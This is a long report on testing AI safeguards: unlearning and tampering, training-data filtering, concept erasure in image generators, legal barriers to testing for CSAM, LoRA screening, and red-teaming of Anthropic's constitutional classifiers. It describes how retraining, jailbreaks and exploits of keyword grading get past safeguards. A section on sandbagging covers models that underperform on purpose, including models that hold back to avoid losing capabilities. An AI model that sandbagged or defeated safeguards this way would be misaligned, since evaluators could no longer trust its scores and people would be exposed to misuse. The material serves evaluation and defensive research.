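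The researchers also asked whether tampering could help evaluators anticipate input attacks that nobody had yet tried. None of the unlearning methods had trained against the five input attacks, so those attacks could stand in for unfamiliar ones. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack that most of the team could not see, and retraining matched or exceeded it in 60 of the 65 models. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst input attack raised the forecast's correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

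These figures are less certain than they look, because all 65 models descend from the same original and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs. The forecasts also worked less well when the Institute supplied its own biology questions. Success in tampering on the first set of questions poorly predicted how the models would do on the second. In a parallel experiment with nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, tampering overcame all the refusal training, but nine models were too few to establish whether the results of tampering and input attacks are correlated. Retraining therefore seems useful as a cautious upper estimate for the questions an evaluator has actually asked, but much less useful as a general measure of how dangerous a model is.

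### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer might do better to keep that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they filtered out every document that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict filter passed suspicious documents to a classifier, which could readmit harmless ones, and used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

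The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They resisted retraining on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best unlearning methods withstood.

Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid representation rerouting, which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking, but taught the filtered models nothing about the hazardous topics. The rerouted model's answers must therefore have come from knowledge it still had.

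Filtering also failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about the text. A model with a search tool could find such texts itself. Circuit breaking made the models bad at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination resisted an attack that used both retraining and supplied text.

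Later research has questioned how much protection filtering gives against retraining. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models in a way that leaves every output the same but changes how fast the models learn. After 293 updates, the filtered model had reached 58.5% on the questions used to retrain it, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. With the rewritten weights, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance once an attacker rewrites the weights this way.

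Their own results are less damning for questions outside the retraining set, where the change raised the filtered model's score from 45% to 54%, closing more than half of the gap to the unfiltered model's 60%. The experiment also used only three runs of each kind and far fewer than 10,000 updates. Their theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. They construct a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden answers but learns them from a single update that supplies them. An evaluator therefore has to measure separately whether a capability is absent and how much retraining it would take to restore it.

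Other researchers are trying to make missing capabilities harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data and also periodically trained the model to do badly on it. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models of proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because larger models are more worrying.

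O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but works badly for broad tendencies such as toxic language. Image generators may be closer to the second case, because human bodies, skin and faces appear in a large share of all photographs, while a fact about a particular virus appears in only a few papers.

### Erasing a concept from an image generator

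Unlearning in image generators is usually called concept erasure. The developer adjusts a finished model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, such as nudity or the style of a living painter. Many methods do this by changing the link between words and pictures. According to *VisualErase* (2026), they redirect a prompt for the erased concept towards something else. The model may then draw a clothed person when a user asks for a nude one, even though the part of it that can draw nude bodies remains.

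*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that prompts with a similar meaning, or prompts designed to get around the erasure, can bring erased concepts back. An evaluator who tries only the obvious words will therefore overrate an erasure method. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) belongs to a line of research that also audits erased models by examining their internal features.

Filtering images before training has had mixed results too. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open-weight image generators, trained the 2.x versions without images that scored high for sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that other researchers later showed these versions could still generate sexually explicit images.

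### When two permitted concepts make a prohibited picture

An image generator can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one, because it can combine things it learned separately. For the same reason, removing CSAM from the training data may not stop a model from generating it if the data still includes ordinary pictures of children and lawful pornography. To prevent this, a developer has to remove one of those two categories entirely. Child safety organisations recommend removing children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

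Creţu and colleagues tested whether this can work. They could not lawfully or ethically use CSAM, so they chose a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. They trained image generators from scratch with and without pictures of children. Even finding the pictures to remove was difficult. The best of more than 20 automated detectors found 93.9% of the images of children in one collection and wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. Missing 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in a training set of billions of images.

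The filtered models still produced images of children in glasses. Depending on the dataset and on how the user searched for a prompt, the user needed seven to twelve attempts for a 95% chance of at least one image that raters thought showed this combination. If twelve were needed, each attempt had a little over a 20% chance of success. Filtering raised the children's average apparent age from about seven and a half to about 15. But a 15-year-old is still legally a child, so making the children look older does not remove the capability.

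These models were trained on a much smaller scale than commercial ones, and a child in glasses may be easier or harder to generate than the combination a developer wants to prevent. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets, because more pictures would escape the filter and the model would generalise better. A developer could instead filter out all pictures of people. An earlier team did this and could no longer get its model to draw people, which would be unacceptable in most image products. With one of the two datasets, even removing only the pictures of children made the model worse at drawing playgrounds.

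The researchers also simulated a perfect training-data filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the model had been trained. They prompted the model by name and with 20 detailed descriptions, five times each, and never got the character. After they retrained the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, about 86 of 100 attempts showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The capability was easy to add even though it had been truly absent. The original training data must have helped because it contains many images similar to a cartoon cat, but it also contains images similar to almost anything a developer would want to keep out of a general image generator.

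Non-consensual intimate images of adults also combine two ingredients, a nude body and a particular person's face. The user of a photo editor supplies the face by uploading a photo, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing facts in the prompt. Filtering the training data can't remove a face the user supplies, so nudity is the only ingredient a developer can take out.

### Models that underperform in tests

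A capability may also be missing from test results because the model performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Someone may have trained it to do so, or an unlearning method may have accidentally taught it to fail in situations that resemble a test. A capable model might also work out for itself that a low score is to its advantage.

*Propensities Please* (2026) examines this last possibility with a test in which models learned that a high score on a data-analysis task would lead their developer to remove capabilities the models would need to keep helping people. The researchers conclude that a model may hold back if it believes such oversight is in place. They say this establishes a propensity but does not prove that any model has held back in a particular evaluation.

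Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect, even for people who know it may be happening. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three of the other models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

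Retraining was much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Retraining on a single correct worked answer from the test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. However, it sometimes improved honest models too, so evaluators could not tell from a higher score which models had been holding back. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to tell them apart, and Taylor and colleagues recommend retraining on examples from the test as a routine precaution. They caution that they had trained their models to underperform in a fairly simple way. If a model reasons its way to a low score, retraining might not restore its performance, or the underperformance might be easier to detect.

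Simpler checks have worked poorly. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 questions about whether they sandbag. One model from Meta falsely incriminated itself on three of them and a smaller one on six, so a model's confession is weak evidence of sandbagging.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a check that neuropsychologists use on patients suspected of faking memory loss. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and the chance of getting ten or fewer is below one in a thousand. A score that low suggests the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A model that always picks the same letter scores about 25%, the same as a model that doesn't know the answers.

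### The cost of restoring a capability

For a provider of open-weight models, the practical question is how much work stands between the published file and the prohibited output. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, a system with a lawful purpose falls under the ban only if the outcome is possible "without requiring significant technical modification". Creţu and colleagues offer a way to express the work as time:

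total time = time to adapt the model + (time per attempt × number of attempts needed)

When customers of a hosted service cannot change the model, the first term is zero, so safeguards have to make the number of attempts needed very large. The researchers argue that adapting an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training a new one, but the measured effort is far lower.

| Study | Model and safeguard | Cost of the attack | Result |
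|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Language model after unlearning | One update on 64 short texts | More than 25 points regained with six of eight methods |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model with filtered training data | About 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, 305 million tokens | Filtered models still showed substantial resistance |
| Creţu and colleagues | Image generator with most pictures of children filtered out | 16 minutes on one graphics processor | The harmless test image took at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model |
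| Creţu and colleagues | Image generator that had never seen the concept | 200 pictures | Success in about 86 of 100 attempts |

For comparison, training the first Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of processor-hours. All four results come from research models or older releases, so they give an idea of scale but can't replace a test of a current product.

Computing power is the smaller part of an attacker's expense. If a suitable processor rents for $3 an hour, the 17-hour attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models costs about $100. Good data on dangerous biology costs far more. The biology texts O'Brien's team used belong to a collection that, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on something similar. Ordinary photographs cost almost nothing, so image generators are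 much cheaper to alter.

If courts measure a "significant" modification by effort, 16 minutes of retraining on rented equipment will hardly qualify. If they measure it by the change in what the model can do, the provider of a thoroughly filtered model has a better argument, because the third party added a capability that the published model lacked. A tampering test could help decide such a case. If retraining on unrelated pictures brings the prohibited output back, the published model already had the capability, and the provider can hardly claim that the third party added it.

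Even if a missing capability takes a lot of work to restore, that may protect people only for a while. The first person to restore it can publish the altered weights, and everyone else then only has to download them.

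## How can anyone test for material that is illegal to create?

Most of the tests described so far end with somebody checking what the model produced. A tester who gets a model to produce CSAM has made an illegal image, so developers and outside researchers have often not tested for it. Under recital 12 of the EU Regulation, however, providers should be able to show that their safeguards work. They therefore need either legal permission to run the direct test or indirect evidence good enough to replace it.

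### Why the direct test can be a crime

Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that British law has covered "pseudo-photographs" since 1994. These are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made, so the law can apply to AI-generated images too. Obviously artificial pictures can fall under a separate offence from 2009, so a tester who asks for a cartoon instead may still break the law.

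Testers cannot know in advance whether a request will fail. The Internet Watch Foundation points out in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that they could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal images. In *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues write that attempting to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the intent and even if the attempt fails. Some of these researchers work at Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse.

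Developers normally respond to a reported jailbreak by trying it, changing a safeguard, and trying the jailbreak again. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law either blocks companies from testing for CSAM or exposes them to significant legal risk if they do, and that they therefore cannot tell when safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

### What recital 13 leaves to each EU country

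Under recital 13 of the Regulation, the AI Act's ban on CSAM generators should not prevent someone from supplying or using a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from a 2011 directive that requires EU countries to punish people who deal in CSAM "without right", which lets national law recognise lawful reasons for doing so. The recital's two examples are authorities investigating crime and the legitimate use of an AI system in red-teaming and evaluation to assess whether it complies with the ban.

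This protects testers from the AI Act but not from criminal law. Recital 15 states that the bans do not stop countries from prosecuting the same conduct under other laws. Each member state therefore decides whether private companies, or only the police, can have a right to generate CSAM in a test. It also decides whether testers need permission beforehand, how long they may keep the results, and whether outsiders may test a system without the provider's agreement.

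A recital cannot create a defence in national criminal law. Companies would therefore be unwise to rely on this one to make compliance testing legitimate wherever a country has a "without right" defence, although it could be read that way. A more cautious reading is that national law must itself recognise testing as a lawful reason. A tester in one country who uses a server in another may need a defence in both.

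The recital also applies only to assessing compliance with the ban. A developer testing its own product before release fits this description better than a university team comparing ten older models for a publication, even though the team's results might help regulators more.

### The UK's authorised testers

The UK government announced on 12 November 2025, in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers. The Crime and Policing Bill has since become law, and section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences.

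Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as the police might with a model they find on a suspect's computer. They may also test whether a technology could be used to create such material, as a developer might before releasing an ordinary image generator. The listed offences include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography or guides to abusing children, and creating intimate images of adults without consent. An earlier version of the Bill covered only the investigation of tools for generating CSAM.

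The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees to recover the government's costs, and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw permission. They may also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to breach the conditions. Parliament must approve the regulations but not the individual authorisations. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". The Act does not specify those safeguards, such as who may see an image or when testers must delete it.

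Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence. It is not clear whether ministers have made the regulations or authorised anybody. Until they do both, a British developer that runs the direct test is no better protected than before. The section does not require any company to test its models.

Authorisation will matter even to researchers who never generate an image. The Act's offence concerning CSAM-generating tools covers possession and carries a maximum sentence of five years, though it was not yet in force in August 2026. It has its own defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and Ofcom, but none for research in general. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says that ministers could use the testing defence to let relevant organisations possess such tools, for example to find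 out what the tools can do.

### The United States

Possessing CSAM is a federal crime in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that companies and researchers who want to test models for it have no federal protection. The article suggests that federal authorities could create a safe harbour, which would shield people from liability if they meet certain conditions.

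A bill by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would instead encourage developers to screen their training data. Cornyn said when announcing it that many companies do not screen for harmful material because the datasets are so large and screening takes so much computing power. The bill would protect companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*, and would fund research on automated detection. The protection is for screening training data, so it would not obviously cover a company that later tries to generate CSAM to test its model. Companies would still need to run that test, because a model trained on clean data might still be able to generate CSAM.

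The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to support independent safety research on AI systems more generally. Many researchers worry that a company will close their accounts if they test its safeguards. A company can promise not to, but its promise would not bind a prosecutor, so testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needs protection in criminal law as well.

### Testing the parts separately

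An evaluator without permission for the direct test can check whether a model has the necessary component abilities. For an image generator, these are depicting children in ordinary scenes, depicting nude adults, and combining concepts it learned separately. The evaluator can test all three with lawful pictures. If a model has all of them, the cautious assumption is that it could also generate CSAM. If it cannot depict nudity at all, even after the tampering tests described earlier, the risk is much lower.

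The third component is the hardest to measure because the evaluator has to substitute a harmless combination for the prohibited one. Creţu and colleagues, for example, used a child wearing glasses. Component tests also show little about safeguards. A product might allow pictures of children and pictures of nude adults but reliably block any request that combines them, and an evaluator who tests only the components would never trigger that block.

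Harmless substitutes can raise their own ethical problems. Offenders often adapt models to reproduce a particular child, so Creţu and colleagues thought their study had to test this. They used public photographs from a celebrity child's social media accounts, believing at the time that publication indicated the child's consent. They now write that they would ideally have sought consent from both child and parent, probably with children who are not famous. They also acknowledge that others could use their methods for detecting children in photographs to collect training images for abusive models.

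### Reading a model's internal activations

Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted to detect harmful models without generating any images. They studied LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image generator to a subject or style. Offenders can easily exchange them. According to the UK government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage linking to models adapted to reproduce 128 named victims of abuse. CivitAI, a platform for sharing image models, reports hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in one month, far too many to test by hand.

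The generators in the study start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. To test a LoRA, the researchers attach it to the generator and supply random noise without any prompt. They record the activations in chosen layers at each step but never convert the result into a picture. They then average the recordings over the steps, and over m samples of noise, to get a signature of the LoRA:

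signature = (1/m) × (recording for sample 1 + … + recording for sample m)

A simple classifier learns to separate the signatures of LoRAs labelled as ordinary, adult or CSAM. The CSAM examples came from authorised organisations, and the researchers did not possess or generate any CSAM.

The method correctly classified every CSAM LoRA in the study. Because the samples were small, the table also shows the highest miss rate consistent with each sample at 95% confidence.

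| Image generator | CSAM LoRAs tested | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as | Ordinary LoRAs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% | 4.21% |

The researchers used only four noise samples for FLUX.1-dev, compared with 512 for the other models, because of security and computing limits. This may partly explain FLUX.1-dev's higher rate of false alarms. The method also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult LoRAs. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the LoRAs' makers could have included CSAM in the training images.

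Even a low false-alarm rate causes problems on a large platform. Suppose users upload 100,000 LoRAs in a month and 100 of them were trained on CSAM. A screen that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 1,100 files, of which only one in eleven was trained on CSAM. The platform could not lawfully generate images to tell which ones. It could refuse to host any of the flagged files, which would be unfair to about 1,000 users, or pass them to an authorised body with enough staff to examine them.

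The researchers also checked whether uploaders could easily defeat the screen. Using ordinary and adult LoRAs, they trained classifiers on unaltered files, then rescaled the weights in the test files without changing what the LoRAs do. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random adult LoRA above a random ordinary one. With rescaling, the score of a simpler classifier that reads the weights directly fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of the activation method rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of disguise, and a determined uploader would try others.

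The method's main limitation is that it detects only whether someone trained a LoRA directly on CSAM. It does not detect a harmful capability that appears only when users combine several harmless LoRAs, or when a general image generator combines what it learned separately about children and nudity. It could therefore help a platform decide what to host, or help police examine a seized file, but a provider could not use it to show that an ordinary photo editor complies with Article 5.

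### Testing the safeguards without an image

Safeguards that act before the image generator runs are easier to test. An evaluator could disconnect the generator, send requests that users might make, and record whether a filter or refusal stops each one before the language model writes a description for the generator. This would measure those safeguards directly, but it would not show what the generator can produce or whether an output filter would catch it. Working only with text still carries some legal risk. The offences covered by the British testing defence include publishing obscene articles and possessing guides to abuse, both of which can consist of text.

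Checking output filters and training data requires comparison with real child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which only a few bodies may legally hold. Hash matching compares files with databases of digital fingerprints of known illegal images, so nobody has to view the images (Society for Computers & Law, *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*). Developers can use it to search a training set. Suriyakumar and colleagues filtered all the datasets for their own LoRAs with Thorn's tools, which combine hash matching with a classifier for material that is not yet in any database.

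Searching by hash finds only known images, so it would be nearly useless for checking a generator's new pictures. For that, a developer needs a classifier that recognises new CSAM, and hashes are not enough to test one because they don't contain the pictures. The developer could send its classifier to an authorised body, which would run the classifier on the images it holds and return only the rates of misses and false alarms. Those rates might understate the classifier's errors on generated pictures if the collection is mostly photographs and the generator's pictures look different.

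Another possibility is a sealed test, in which software generates an image, a classifier scores it, and the system deletes it before anyone sees it. This would spare staff from viewing the material and make a leak less likely. But the test would still create the image, so testers would still need a legal defence. Automatic deletion would work better as a condition that a government imposes on authorised testers.

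### Intimate images of adults

Testers can directly check whether a system will create intimate images of an adult if that person consents. Britain's offence of creating such images, in force since 6 February 2026, applies only when the person pictured has not consented and the creator does not reasonably believe they have, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). A tester can therefore upload a photograph of a willing colleague, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok, and see whether the safeguards work.

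Each volunteer's consent should cover the particular pictures, who will see them and when the tester will delete them. An employee whose manager asks for volunteers may not feel free to refuse, so developers would do better to use outside volunteers. A few volunteers also cannot represent everyone. A filter that recognises celebrities may protect an actor but not a teacher, so a test with unknown volunteers could understate how well famous people are protected, and a test with celebrities would overstate how well everyone else is.

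Tests with adults can provide some evidence about CSAM too. If a photo editor readily undresses a consenting adult, its protection of children depends heavily on recognising that a photograph shows a child. An evaluator could test this recognition with photographs of clothed children, used with their parents' permission, by requesting only harmless edits and checking the age detector's result. Asking the editor to make a nude adult look younger would not be safe, because it could produce an illegal image even though the adult had consented.

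### Could testing exemptions be abused?

Offenders might claim to be researchers if the law excused anyone who said they were testing. The British scheme largely prevents this by requiring ministers to authorise each tester in advance. Authorised testers could still keep images, store them carelessly or leak a prompt that works. The Delegated powers memorandum justifies the power to fine testers on the basis that some may seriously breach their conditions. Reviewers can also suffer psychologically from what they have to look at.

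A narrow scheme also has drawbacks. If ministers authorise mainly developers, companies will be testing their own products, and the Act does not require them to publish what they find. An independent researcher who suspects that a popular app is unsafe may have to wait for permission to test it while people continue to use it.

The harm that testing might reduce is growing. International Business Times UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with more than 4,500 in all of 2025. Research by Childlight, a child safety institute in Edinburgh, found that reports of AI-related child sexual exploitation rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. Childlight's data director cautioned that better detection and reporting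 might explain some of the increase.

These figures do not show how many images better testing would have prevented, because many offenders adapt open-weight models that their providers can no longer control. The case for an exemption is strongest where a provider can still act on the results, as with hosted services and unreleased open-weight models. For these, letting an authorised team make a few recorded attempts in a secure facility seems less risky than leaving offenders to discover whether the safeguards work.

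## How are safeguards tested against determined users?

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, while safeguard evaluations take a dangerous capability as given and measure how much time, money and skill a hostile user needs to reach it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed the most difficult simulated cyberattack the UK AI Security Institute had yet designed. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, with no human help. The Institute ran this test without the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting in attacks, so the result shows what the safeguards have to contain but not whether they can contain it.

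Careless testing favours the developer in both kinds of evaluation. It makes a model look less capable than it is and its safeguards look harder to defeat than they are, since someone else may find an easier way past them.

Developers can use the test results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two forms. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the model has the capability, the developer must argue that the safeguards keep people from misusing it. The provider of a photo editor that renders bodies realistically can make only the second argument.

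### Choosing the attacker

Under the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, a developer begins by stating what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind, and what it assumes about them. It then lists its safeguards. Some act inside the system, such as refusal training, some keep hostile people from getting access, and some maintain the other safeguards over time. Next, the developer assembles evidence that the safeguards work, which third parties either gather or check. It also plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify releasing the system.

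The choice of attacker largely determines how demanding the test is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It calls for a red team that is better at evading safeguards than the average novice of this kind and has at least the same resources, including information about the safeguards. It also says the developer should pay red-teamers well for success and choose people with no other stake in the result, such as shares in the company.

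Using experts makes the test cautious but less realistic. If an expert defeats a safeguard in seven hours, a novice working alone would probably need much longer. But the novice may not have to work alone, because the expert's method could end up on a forum.

Red-teamers also need to be able to adapt, because a real attacker who is refused changes the request and tries again. A test that allows only prepared prompts leaves out most of what a determined user does. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) told the red team how their safeguards were designed. For most of the programme, they also told red-teamers which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once. A real attacker would rarely get such reliable feedback.

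### One-off and reusable jailbreaks

Most published tests look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the harmful requests in a subject. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simplified model, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has a 0.6% chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step process.

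Making an abusive picture takes one step, so the user's chance of success would be the full 60%. A bypass that works only once is a minor finding in a weapons test, but it can be enough to humiliate a colleague. A reusable bypass is worse because it lets many users target many victims, but evaluators of image generators can't ignore ones that work only once.

Evaluators also define "universal" differently. Sharma and colleagues looked for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of their questions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test in which an attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. An attack that worked on seven questions out of eight would be universal under the second definition but not the first. A developer could therefore truthfully report that nobody found a universal jailbreak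 even if some attacks worked most of the time.

### Grading the answers

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer, so evaluators have to grade what it produces. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each question, then turned the key facts in its answers into a marking scheme. Another language model checked how many of those facts appeared in each red-teamer's result. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

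Keyword marking, which scores answers by whether they mention listed facts, can be exploited. The best-scoring red-teamers had mostly done this, either by rewording the questions until they were fairly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to mention many of the facts. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested keyword marking by inserting realistic mistakes into good answers. It lowered the score for only 10.5% of the mistakes, compared with 50.9% for a second method, in which a language model compares each part of an answer with reference answers.

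Chemical weapons experts also chose the more effective answer in 120 pairs. The comparison method matched their choices 88% of the time, and keyword marking 75%. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 72% of the time, so the keywords added very little. The experts covered only four tasks, and even the comparison method missed about half of the inserted mistakes.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model complied would have treated the two attacks as equally serious. The difference also suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

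### Two generations of Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on a single type of safeguard comes from Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers, which are language models trained to block dangerous exchanges. Developers write a list of permitted and prohibited subjects, called a constitution, and use a language model to generate thousands of training examples of each. In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's request, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

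Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine answered more than six at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five.

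However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate few customers would accept. A filter that blocked everything would survive any attack, so a result like this means little without the rate of harmless requests refused.

The researchers then built a more usable version. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests using a prepared set of attacks kept out of its training, it blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human red team did not attack this version. Its thousands of hours of work provide strong evidence only about the earlier version, which was too restrictive to sell.

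Cunningham and colleagues later tested a version of the 2025 design that refused only 0.073% of traffic. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk bypasses, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Four of these got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work by the red-teamers' own estimates.

The researchers responded with three changes. A classifier now assesses each answer together with the request, which makes disguised exchanges easier to recognise. A first check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final system, that first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the activations the protected model already produces as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system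 then combines both scores.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that answered all eight questions | Traffic refused | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
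| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last column shows the classifiers' compute as a percentage of what the older classifiers use, not of the compute needed to run the model. If the 2025 design adds about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system, at 3.5, adds less than 1%. This saving also matters for safety, because a company is more likely to protect all its products if the protection takes little compute.

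Refusals have fallen less than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the earlier paper, but they measured the 2025 design at 0.073%. At 0.05%, a service with ten million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them, some correctly. Scientists probably receive a disproportionate share of the mistaken refusals, since the increase Sharma and colleagues measured was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

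In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, testers found one high-risk bypass of the final system, which took 30 hours to find. This is encouraging, but one bypass is very little to base a rate on. Even if the system were just as easy to bypass as the 2025 design, testers making 198,000 attempts would have more than a 10% chance of finding at most one high-risk bypass. The rewards and half of the questions also changed between the tests.

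A zero in the table covers only results from the paid programme. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether those experts also attacked the final system.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

Evaluators can easily rerun a list of known attack prompts whenever a system changes, but the score depends heavily on what is in the list. Sharma and colleagues tried a random tenth of their red team's prompts on several systems. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because the red-teamers had changed many of the questions so much that an honest answer was no longer dangerous. Judged by this list alone, that model would seem to resist about 84% of attacks. The researchers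 avoided this problem in their later automated test by removing prompts that also failed on an unprotected model.

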